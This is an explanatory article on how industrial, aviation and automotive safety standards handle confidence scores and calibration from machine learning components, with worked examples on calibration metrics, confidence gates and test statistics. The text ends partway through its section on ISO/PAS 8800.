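# How Assurance Standards Treat Confidence Reporting from Machine Learning Components

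## Confidence, calibration and what a standard can ask for

Many machine learning components attach a confidence to each output. A pedestrian detector in a car draws a box around a shape in the camera image, labels it "pedestrian" and adds the number 0.93. A program that reads photographs of skin returns "melanoma, 0.71", and a chatbot writes that it is fairly sure of a date. A confidence output is a number, range, phrase or refusal that indicates how likely a particular output is to be right. The car's software may use it to decide whether to brake, and a doctor may use it to choose which photographs to examine again. If the number is badly wrong, both act on a wrong estimate of the risk.

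An assurance standard sets out what a developer must do, and what evidence the developer must produce, to give others good reason to rely on a system. Committees of engineers write most of these standards, under bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The evidence often goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A standard can require a confidence output, require proof that the reported confidence is reliable, or leave the matter to the developer.

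How binding such a requirement is depends on the kind of document. A law binds everyone it covers. The EU AI Act, for example, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" (the word has a wider meaning in the Act than in statistics), and authorities can fine those who fall short. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, and its "shall" binds only companies that claim to conform to it. The EU links laws and standards through harmonised standards. Once the EU has cited one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, point out that the company may still choose another way to comply, and that it remains responsible for meeting the law in either case. Guidance is weaker still, since US Food and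 Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on medical devices, for example, only explains how the agency currently interprets the law, and manufacturers may comply in other ways.

### The forms a confidence output takes

A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, usually produces a class probability. The network computes a raw score $z_k$ for every class $k$, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

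$$\hat{p}_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The component reports the class with the largest value, and that value is its confidence. Nothing in the formula ensures that answers with a confidence of 0.93 are right 93 times in 100, even though the values add up to 1 as probabilities do. A model that estimates a quantity gives an interval instead, such as "between 31 and 35 metres, 90%".

Conformal prediction uses a model's scores, even unreliable ones, to build a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces the method to Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version. The developer sets aside, say, 500 labelled images that the model never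 saw in training, and for each one computes 1 minus the softmax value that the model gave to the true class, so a large result means a bad mistake. With a target error rate $\alpha$ of 10%, the developer sorts the 500 results from small to large and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, which is the 451st. If that result is 0.85, the component returns every class with a softmax value of at least 0.15 for each new image, which may mean one class for an easy image and four or five for a hard one.

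For new cases from the same population as the 500, the set $C(X)$ contains the true answer $Y$ with a probability that has limits on both sides:

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 500 calibration images and a 90% target, the prediction sets contain the true label between 90% and 90.2% of the time. This figure is an average over possible draws of the 500 images as well as over new cases. With 1,000 images, Angelopoulos and Bates put the typical coverage from a single draw between 88% and 92%. The guarantee holds even if the softmax values are pure noise, but the sets then become too large to be useful. An average of 90% can also hide large differences between groups. If 90% of patients belong to group A and 10% to group B, sets that always contain the true label for A and never for B still reach exactly 90%.

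A language model can state its confidence in words, either as a percentage ("about 80% sure") or with a hedge such as "probably". These statements are themselves generated text, and only measurement can show whether they track the model's accuracy. A model can also abstain, which means it declines to answer or hands the case to a person because its confidence is too low. A confidence gate does something similar by rule, acting on an output only when the confidence exceeds a set threshold. Vasudevan, Abdullatif and colleagues (2022) propose such a gate for automated lane keeping in *A Framework to Handle Uncertainties of Machine Learning Models*. Their monitor passes control to the driver or to a fail-safe mode when the model is too uncertain, and it gives the driver a set time to take over.

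### Two other things called "confidence"

Standards and regulatory documents also use the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" for two different things, so a reader can easily mistake what a clause requires. One is a confidence output, such as the 0.93 on the pedestrian, which applies to one shape in one image. The other is performance uncertainty, which applies to a test result. If a melanoma detector finds 180 of 200 known melanomas in a test, its measured sensitivity (the share of real cases that it finds) is 90%. Because 200 is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval around that figure runs from about 85% to about 93%. A detector that answers only yes or no still has this kind of uncertainty, even though it has no confidence output.

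Argument confidence is a judgement of how strongly the evidence in a safety case justifies belief in its conclusion. An engineer may have little confidence in a case with excellent numbers, for instance because every test drive took place on a dry road.

The two meanings of confidence are related. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues name both the model's own confidence and the sampling of the test data as sources of uncertainty in measured performance. But a clause that requires confidence intervals around accuracy figures does not require anyone to show the doctor a confidence score for the photograph being assessed.

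### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence output can be good in two ways. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formal version. If $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, the model is perfectly calibrated when

$$P\big(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p\big)=p \quad\text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

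When a model is calibrated, 80% of the outputs it gives 80% confidence are correct. *V-ECE* (2026) traces the idea to work on forecasting in the 1970s and 1980s. Calibration matters most when another component uses the confidence value in a calculation. Guo and colleagues give the example of a car that should rely more on its other sensors when the camera network is unsure. This works only if the network is right as often as the car's software assumes from the confidence it reports.

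Discrimination is how well confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

No finite test can check the calibration equation at every value of $p$. Testers therefore sort the outputs into $M$ bands by confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each band. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs $|B_m|$ in each band $B_m$ out of $n$ in all:

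$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The Brier score, which began in weather forecasting, needs no bands. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower values are better for both measures. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 major metrics, so a clause that asks for "calibrated confidence" without naming one leaves the developer a wide choice.

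An example shows how the measures come apart. A model produces 1,000 outputs at three levels of confidence, and 800 of them are right.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Wrong | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 90 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The model is overconfident at every level. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.07. For the Brier score, each right answer at 0.95 adds 0.05² and each wrong one adds 0.95², so the top row totals 55.5. The other rows add 66 and 26, and dividing the sum of 147.5 by 1,000 outputs gives a Brier score of 0.1475. The AUROC is about 0.71.

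A second model could give the same answers but attach a confidence of 0.80 to every one. Its ECE would be 0, the best possible score, because 80% of the answers are right. But a user couldn't use its confidence scores to decide which outputs to check, because they are all the same. Its AUROC would be 0.5, and its Brier score would be 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, worse than the overconfident model's.

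The Brier score reflects the difference because it measures both qualities. Lane gives the standard formula for splitting it into parts, which is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability measures calibration as the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and is 0.0055 for the first model. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each band lies from the overall 80%, and is 0.018 for that model. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers, so it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models. The first model therefore scores 0.0055 − 0.018 + 0.16 = 0.1475, while the second scores 0.16 because its reliability and resolution terms are both zero.

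Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that for ECE and the other calibration measures then in use, a predictor never does worse by replacing all its forecasts with their average. In one of their examples, the true probabilities lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who knows and reports them exactly gets an ECE of at least 1/3 when the forecasts aren't grouped into bands, because almost every forecast is a different number and is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 gets an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Hartline and colleagues construct a measure that doesn't reward such misreporting, but it must still approach zero for any calibrated predictor, including one that always reports the base rate. A predictor can therefore meet a limit on calibration error while reporting useless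 confidence values, so a standard meant to elicit useful ones must also require discrimination.

Calibration is also the easier of the two to repair. Guo and colleagues found that the large image networks of 2017 were overconfident, and they removed much of the error with a one-parameter correction fitted on held-out data after training. Lane cites later work in which some newer designs are among the best calibrated. In the example, relabelling 0.95 as 0.90, 0.80 as 0.70 and 0.60 as 0.50 brings the ECE to 0. The Brier score improves only to 0.142 and the AUROC stays at 0.71, because the same right and wrong answers are still grouped together.

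Discrimination determines what a confidence gate can achieve. With the original labels, a gate at 0.9 acts on the 600 outputs at 0.95 and holds back the other 400. It stops 140 of the 200 errors, lets 60 through, and holds back 260 right answers. One in ten of the outputs that pass is wrong, compared with one in five without the gate, though the 0.95 label implies one in 20. A gate at 0.7 holds back only 50 right answers but stops only 50 errors. The higher gate therefore catches 90 more errors and delays 210 more right answers, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a delay does. A doctor can look at a photograph again, but if a car's gate rejects a correct detection of a pedestrian, the car may not brake. After the relabelling, no output exceeds 0.9, so a gate left at 0.9 would hold back everything.

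### The rule of three

Suppose that a developer tests a system and sees no failure at all. The true failure rate may still be above zero, and a simple rule bounds it. If each trial fails with probability $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

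The rule uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use the rule when reporting series of operations without a death, and recommended it for $n$ above 30. Three hundred trials without an event support a claim that the event rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. The number of trials needed soon becomes impractical. According to Vasudevan and colleagues, the strictest automotive safety grade requires fewer than $10^{-8}$ catastrophic events per driving hour, and it would take some 300 million hours without such an event to support that claim from the driving record alone.

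The rule gives a performance uncertainty, but it does not settle how much that result should raise argument confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out for tests in which people try to draw harmful output from an AI model. If none of 520 prompts succeeds, the rule of three puts the rate of harmful output below about 0.6%. If the question is whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%, 458 clean prompts are enough to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower figure. If it is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, all 520 clean prompts multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, which should hardly change anyone's mind.

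Both calculations need independent trials that resemble real use, and a test plan set in advance. A developer who keeps testing until some run of 300 trials has no failures cannot use the rule. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses the related problem of when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. It gives a bound on the chance of encountering a new kind, and the bound is valid whenever testing stops.

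### When the population changes

Calibration depends on both the model and the population of cases it is used on. Suppose that, of the 600 outputs at 0.95 in the example, 500 came from daylight images, of which 470 were right, and 100 came from night images, of which 70 were right. Overall accuracy is 90%. If the car later drives so much at night that half of its 0.95 outputs come from night images, their overall accuracy falls to 82%, even though the model has not changed.

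Calibration also depends on how common the condition being detected is. A detector might be four times as likely to give a confidence of 0.80 to a melanoma as to a harmless mole. In a specialist clinic where half the lesions are melanomas, 80% of the lesions given that confidence are melanomas, so the confidence is correct. Among people for whom one lesion in 20 is a melanoma, the share falls to 17%, and the detector is no longer calibrated even though it separates melanomas from moles as well as before.

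Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because its guarantee covers only new cases drawn from the same population as the held-out images. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a partial remedy of running the procedure separately for each group, which works for groups that the developer has thought of and has enough data on.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) built a large benchmark for the problem in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, examined how it affects a gate. They used detectors that find cars in lidar data (point clouds from a laser scanner) and rejected detections on which four separately trained networks disagreed or had low confidence. They chose the rejection threshold in one condition so that, in an average frame, wrong detections made up no more than a set share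 of those accepted. They then used the same threshold in another condition.

With the limit at 10%, a threshold set in clear weather let the estimated share of wrong detections rise from 9% to 17% in rain. The AUROC rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, so a developer who monitored only discrimination would have missed the problem. The share rose because wrong detections were more common in rain (42% of all detections, against 33%) and were distributed differently across the frames. The AUROC did drop between near and far cars, from 0.915 to 0.845 on one dataset. A stricter limit of 1% held in some transfers, but the thresholds that met it discarded at least 71% of the correct detections.

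These figures are based on treating every frame as an independent trial, but frames taken half a second apart on the same drive are not independent. The rainy drives also differed from the dry ones in place and traffic, so rain may not be the cause. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, they could not tell from the data whether any given transferred threshold met the 1% limit. The experiment shows how the failure could happen and makes it plausible, but does not establish how often it happens. More data of the same kind would settle that. By the rule of three, a 1% limit requires about 300 recordings in rain with no wrong detection among those accepted, and the validation data included only 24 daytime recordings in rain.

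## Industrial and aviation safety standards

A limit of 1% on wrong detections, the stricter of the two that Patel and Jung tried, would be very loose in industrial safety, where engineers distinguish between protection that fails dangerously once in a million hours and once in a hundred million. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people from machinery and industrial processes. One such system is the light curtain that stops a press when a hand crosses the beam. Other industries have derived standards from IEC 61508, including ISO 26262 for cars.

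### Targets set as rates of failure

Under IEC 61508, engineers first estimate how often people would be harmed without any protection, and decide what rate is tolerable. A safety function must then reduce the rate of harm to the tolerable level. For example, if a pressure vessel would burst once in 10 years without a shut-off valve, and the tolerable rate is one burst in 5,000 years, the valve may fail on no more than one in 500 of the occasions when it has to close. The standard sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and one in 500 falls in SIL 2.

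For a valve that has to close once a year or less, the target is a chance of failure per demand. For a function in frequent or constant use, such as a sensor that keeps a warehouse robot from hitting people, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Rarely needed: chance of failing on demand | In frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
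| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A failure is dangerous if it stops the safety function from working. A light curtain that halts the press for no reason has failed safely, and the failure does not count against the target.

Engineers can calculate these rates for hardware, because relays and processors break at random and field records show how often. Software failures are systematic, which in IEC 61508 means that they have a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design or the process behind it. The standard does not require a calculated rate for such failures. It lists techniques for specifying, reviewing and testing software, and recommends them more strongly as the SIL rises, on the assumption that a careful process leaves few dangerous bugs.

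A machine learning component's errors fit this scheme badly. When a pedestrian detector misses someone in fog, no part has broken and the code has run as written. The same image would produce the same error every time, so the nearest category is systematic failure. But the developer cannot remove the error the way a programmer removes a bug. Retraining the network on foggy images will correct some errors and may introduce others, and a network that is wrong on one frame in 1,000 may be the best anyone can build. Its error rate is an expected property of the design, but the hardware calculation does not include it.

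Some of the software techniques are also of little use for neural networks. IEC 61508 recommends tests that run every statement and every branch of the code, which in ordinary software forces the tester to try many different situations. A neural network performs much the same multiplications on every image and has hardly any branches, so a test on one photograph can run nearly all of its code and reveal almost nothing about how it will handle other photographs.

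IEC 61508 gives no explicit credit for a confidence output. Its closest equivalent is the credit it gives for self-tests. If a controller checks its own memory and stops the machine in time when it finds an error, engineers may exclude the failures that the check catches from the total of dangerous failures. The share of dangerous failures that the check catches is called the diagnostic coverage, and 99% counts as high. A confidence gate does something similar when it catches a wrong output before the machine acts on it. However, diagnostic coverage applies to random hardware failures, so a developer could not simply claim it for misclassifications.

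### ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO and IEC address machine learning directly in technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). A technical report contains no requirements, so a manufacturer can use it but cannot claim to conform to it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition.

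The document acknowledges that AI in a complex, incompletely described environment brings a kind of uncertainty that current functional safety assessments do not cover. Part of the problem is that nobody can write a full specification. In one of its examples, a car must detect every pedestrian on the road, so the developer would have to define every form a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair.

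TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well existing safety standards can deal with it. Developers can apply those standards to Class I technology as they would to any other software. Examples include a simple linear function with hand-set parameters and the C++ libraries that run a neural network. For Class II technology, the standards cover part of the work, and developers can find additional design and testing methods for the rest. For Class III technology, no known method reduces the risk enough. Deep learning models themselves are usually in Class II or III.

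A separate scale, the usage level, describes what the AI does.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system without making automated decisions, for example as a diagnostic |
| B1 | Helps to develop the system, and the resulting function can make automated decisions |
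| B2 | Helps to develop the system, and the resulting function makes no automated decisions |
| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act |
| D | Stands outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the design keeps the two apart |

Class and level together determine what the developer has to do. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class, and the model may keep learning in use. At all other levels, learning must stop before deployment, Class II technology needs extra requirements worked out for the case, and Class III technology has no accepted route.

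A confidence output that only feeds a diagnostic seems to belong at A2. If a gate uses the output to decide whether a robot stops, the output helps make a safety decision, and A1 seems to fit better. The drafters allow for this reading, noting that the assessment of a diagnostic can change with how critical it is to safety.

The standards also favor systems that can tolerate a failure over those that rely only on a better model. One design pairs the AI component with a simpler back-up built without AI, which may be another controller or just a switch that cuts the power. A monitor checks the AI and switches to the back-up when it detects a problem. The monitor may itself use AI if the developer can show that it is independent enough of the component it checks. Another design is a "safety cage", in which a conventional function calculates the range of safe actions and keeps the AI's commands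 within it. If the limits are too simple, the machine ends up behaving like the limiter, and the AI adds nothing. Developers can also run several different networks and compare their outputs.

The monitor can use a confidence output to check how uncertain the network is. It can also check whether the input resembles the training data or whether the output stays within known bounds. The document describes confidence as useful for monitoring but says that it "requires careful calibration to a probability". It warns that classifiers often fail silently by giving confident wrong answers, which can happen on inputs far from the training data and after tiny changes to an ordinary image. A monitor that relies on confidence alone would miss these errors, which is a good reason to combine it with the other checks. The document also suggests that a system should fall back to reduced operation when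 the certainty of an output drops, and it allows developers to include limits on estimated uncertainty in their acceptance criteria.

TR 5469 gives no numerical requirements for this guidance. In one worked example, a car's camera network is Class II at level A1, and confidence is one of seven properties the network ought to have. The entry for confidence is a question, "How to consider confidence levels in the context of DL?" (deep learning). The example then analyses a different property, the specification of the data, and gives no measure or threshold for confidence. In the other worked example, a warehouse robot stops when a neural network's depth image shows something too close, and the list of properties does not include confidence. A developer can therefore use a confidence output to trigger a switch to a back-up, but TR 5469 sets no calibration error for the output to meet and no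 fixed reduction in the failure rate for using it.

Industrial safety standards give low priority to confidence scores shown to people. IEC 61508 ranks ways of reducing risk, with safe design first, protective devices second and information for users last. TR 5469 provides methods only for AI in protective devices. It mentions "uncertainty wrappers", software that estimates the quality of a model's decision and can pass the estimate to a person, but it also notes that human oversight can add risk. It gives the example of a driver who has not noticed black ice, does not understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

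### The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series

The successor to TR 5469 is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. It was planned before the report was published, as *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) listed the report as due "to continue as TS". The specification has three parts. ISO/IEC registered the project for Part 1, on requirements, in May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance, and ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* describes it as covering terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. Part 3 contains examples of application, and the comment period on ISO/IEC's committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. According to *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, the whole series was still under development in July 2026.

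The series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions, a scope that ISO/IEC describes as unchanged from the original. The change in legal form matters for confidence outputs because "requires careful calibration" could become a requirement that an assessor checks. An assessor could check it only if it named a measure, set a limit and described the test population. While the series remains in draft, a manufacturer has no clause in it to conform to, and a confidence output earns no credit under it.

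### A detector that makes 36 errors an hour

Suppose that a network looks for people in front of a machine, processes 10 frames a second and is wrong on one frame in 1,000. That comes to 36,000 frames and 36 errors an hour. The manufacturer wants fewer than $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures an hour, which is the entry to SIL 2, and adds a confidence gate that stops the machine whenever confidence is too low. The rate of dangerous failures is then

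$$\lambda = r \times e \times d \times m$$

where $r$ is the number of frames an hour, $e$ the share of frames with an error, $d$ the share of errors that would be dangerous, and $m$ the share of dangerous errors that the gate misses. If every error is dangerous, $d$ is 1 and $m$ has to stay below $10^{-6}/36$, or about one in 36 million. A gate with the 99% coverage that IEC 61508 calls high would miss one in 100. The gate at 0.9 in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs missed 60 errors out of 200.

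Treating every error as dangerous is much too strict. Most frames show nobody in the machine's path, and a false alarm only stops the machine. Each frame also lasts only a tenth of a second, so the next one may correct an error before the machine has moved far. If only one error in 10,000 could lead to harm, the gate can be allowed to miss one dangerous error in 3,600. That target is far easier to meet, but the manufacturer now needs evidence for the one-in-10,000 figure, and if that figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the final rate will be too.

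The calculation understates the risk if it assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the machine ignores single frames, so a person is in danger only after five wrong frames in a row. With independent errors, such a run would occur about $3.6 \times 10^{-11}$ times an hour, and the machine would meet its target without any gate. But frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a network that overlooks a person in a grey coat against a grey wall will probably overlook the same person in the next frame. If each wrong frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 36 wrong frames an hour form about 3.6 runs, of which about 2.4 last for five frames or more. If all of these longer runs are dangerous, the gate can miss only about one in 2.4 million for the machine to meet its target. The gate's misses will cluster too, because nearly identical frames receive nearly identical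 confidence.

Some errors produce no confidence value for the gate to check. For example, a detector that misses a person draws no box. The gate could catch this error only if the network also output a confidence value for the space being empty.

The target is also hard to verify. By the rule of three, showing a rate below $10^{-6}$ an hour takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Running continuously, one machine would need about 340 years and a fleet of 1,000 would need about four months. Testing the gate separately would take just as long. To show that it misses fewer than one error in 36 million, the developer would have to test it on 108 million errors and have it catch every one. At 36 errors an hour, collecting them would take 3 million hours.

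The developer can speed this up only by collecting errors faster than normal use would produce them, with simulation or a test set full of difficult scenes. TR 5469 considers it appropriate to over-represent rare events with severe consequences, in proportion to the risk. The result then depends on how well the chosen scenes represent the errors that occur in use. Even with such testing, TR 5469 expects only a statistical confidence interval on the maximum error, with no hard upper bound. The interval is a measure of performance uncertainty and holds only while the inputs in service resemble those in the test.

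### Aviation

An industrial monitor usually hands control to another machine, whereas a cockpit has a trained crew. The information the crew gets about an output could therefore matter as much as an automatic monitor's response to it. The industry's standards committees and the European regulator each address machine learning in aviation.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aircraft systems, have been drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Their committee described the seventh draft to the US Federal Aviation Administration in August 2025 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The first issue covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and do not learn in service. It also stops at development assurance level C, the middle of five grades, so developers cannot use it where the hazard assessment demands level A or B. IEC 61508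 assigns a rate to a safety function, whereas the draft's main control on novelty is to keep machine learning out of the most critical functions.

The committee describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The decision about how many errors to accept therefore comes before the aircraft flies and is based on measured performance. Performance uncertainty has a clear role in that decision. The committee's outline gives no role to a confidence output or to run-time monitoring, although the full text might. The outline also leaves human factors out of the first issue, so guidance on what to tell a pilot about an output's reliability has to come later. A subgroup plans to identify the human concerns. In August 2025 the committee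 was aiming to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE lists a target of 31 December 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) classifies AI by its relation to the people who use it. At Level 1 it assists them, at Level 2 it acts under their oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The second issue of the agency's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2, including on explainability and on teams of humans and AI. In this framework, explainability includes the information users need to understand a system's outputs and limitations, in as much detail as the situation calls for. That would include an indication of how reliable an output is.

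EASA also recognises that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The human role has to be workable, with training, alerts and a way to override the system. This is a demanding condition for a confidence output, because a pilot who sees "traffic, 60%" on a display needs to know what to do at 60% and have time to do it. EASA says authorities should also ask how an operator will detect falling performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment, which could include a loss of calibration over months of service.

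EASA's research has also covered the monitoring of individual outputs. *CoDANN II*, a study by Daedalean and EASA, has sections on estimating and validating uncertainty and on run-time monitoring of a neural network that detects other aircraft. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) lists four building blocks of EASA's approach: trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors, and safety risk mitigation.

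EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the specifications as independent of specific technologies and as covering transparency, human oversight and safety over the life cycle. Such a rule can require a manufacturer to tell the crew about a system's limits without specifying how, so a confidence score would be one of several possible ways to comply.

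In June 2026, EASA released a third issue of the concept paper for comment, extending the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3. At Level 3, there may be no pilot able to read a reliability indication. In that case the aircraft's systems would have to act on it, and the developer would have to make the same calculation as the maker of the detector with 36 errors an hour.

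## Road vehicles under ISO/PAS 8800

A car has no trained crew, and its software must handle uncertain detections around people who never agreed to rely on it. Three ISO documents divide the safety work by the cause of the hazard.

ISO 26262, the automotive standard derived from IEC 61508, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken connection in a radar or a bug in a program. ISO 21448, which addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough. If a camera cannot pick out a person in thick fog, the fog is a triggering condition, meaning a specific condition that sets off a hazardous reaction. Patel and Jung point out that ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to evaluate how the system responds to such conditions.

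ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It covers AI elements in series-production vehicles. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) sooner than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 contains requirements, so a manufacturer can claim to conform to it, and it adapts the two older standards without replacing either.

Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian at night. If its processor froze, ISO 26262 covers the failure. If the camera's resolution was too low to show a person at that distance, ISO 21448 covers it. If the network's training data included too few people at night, this is still a performance weakness, but ISO/PAS 8800 supplies the method for tracing it to the data. *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (Mickle and Nelson, 2025), slides from a software vendor and a safety consultancy, lists model design and gaps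 in the model's requirements as the other causes to look for.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers systems that ISO 21448 does not. An engine controller that uses AI to improve its own performance does not have to interpret its surroundings, so only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the same two documents to software that estimates a battery's remaining charge.

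In February 2026 ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. A month later it abandoned the proposal for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, which would have contained general requirements. The 2024 text therefore remains current.

### From a safety goal to a threshold

Engineers first analyse the hazards of the whole vehicle and set a goal, such as avoiding collisions with pedestrians. Older standards cover this step. ISO/PAS 8800 applies from the point where engineers assign a safety requirement to the AI system and define the input space, the range of situations and sensor data that the system has to handle.

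The developer then refines the requirement until a test can check it. Hawkins (2025) quotes the rules for this step in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example from the British standards body BSI. The developer must justify each refined requirement and trace it to a source, such as an assigned safety requirement, a critical scenario or a known cause of errors. Problems found in service are another source, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026).

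In an example from Mickle and Nelson, the vehicle's engineers want the chance that the network misses a nearby pedestrian twice in a row to stay below $10^{-6}$ per hour. The developer may be unable to calculate that chance because the range of possible scenes is too large. The refined requirement therefore has two parts. In testing, the network must not miss a nearby pedestrian twice in a row over a set number of driving hours. The developer must also show, qualitatively, that the pedestrians are diverse enough.

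As with the industrial detector, it would take 3 million hours to support the original figure by driving alone. With fewer hours, the developer has to rely on the diversity of the pedestrians and on other evidence. How far these make up for the missing hours is a question of argument confidence.

The last step is to choose a measure and a pass mark. Mickle and Nelson report that the specification suggests thresholds for false negatives, false positives and signal-to-noise ratios. A detector can meet the first two without reporting any confidence, because they are limits on measured performance.

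If the AI system falls short of a requirement, or meets it in only part of the input space, the developer must report this to the team responsible for the vehicle. Patel and Jung tested a confidence gate whose threshold held in clear weather but failed in rain when they counted single frames. That result would call for such a report. They propose a statistical test with three possible results for each new condition: the target is met, it is not met, or the data are inconclusive. The statistical example in ISO 21448 does not address differences between conditions because it assumes a single environment.

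Patel and Jung also show that a useless gate can satisfy a badly chosen limit. They average the share of wrong detections over frames, and a frame in which the gate accepts nothing counts as zero. If the gate accepts detections in fewer than 1% of frames, the average stays below 1% even when every accepted detection is wrong. A developer who sets only the error limit could therefore approve a detector that hardly ever reports a car, so Patel and Jung also report the share of correct detections that the gate accepts.

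*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The older standards do not provide that conversion for Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself under some conditions and the driver takes over on request. A precise threshold for the network is of little use if it is derived from a guessed error rate. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 includes a related concession that detailed requirements are impossible because AI has so many uses in vehicles and the technology changes so fast. The document instead offers principles for building a separate safety argument for each project.

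### Calibration as an option

The public text of ISO/PAS 8800 lists calibration as an option but does not require it. ISO sells the 172-page document for 227 Swiss francs, and the free sample ends with the introduction, so the wording of most clauses is not public. The headings and the requirements that Hawkins quotes are public.

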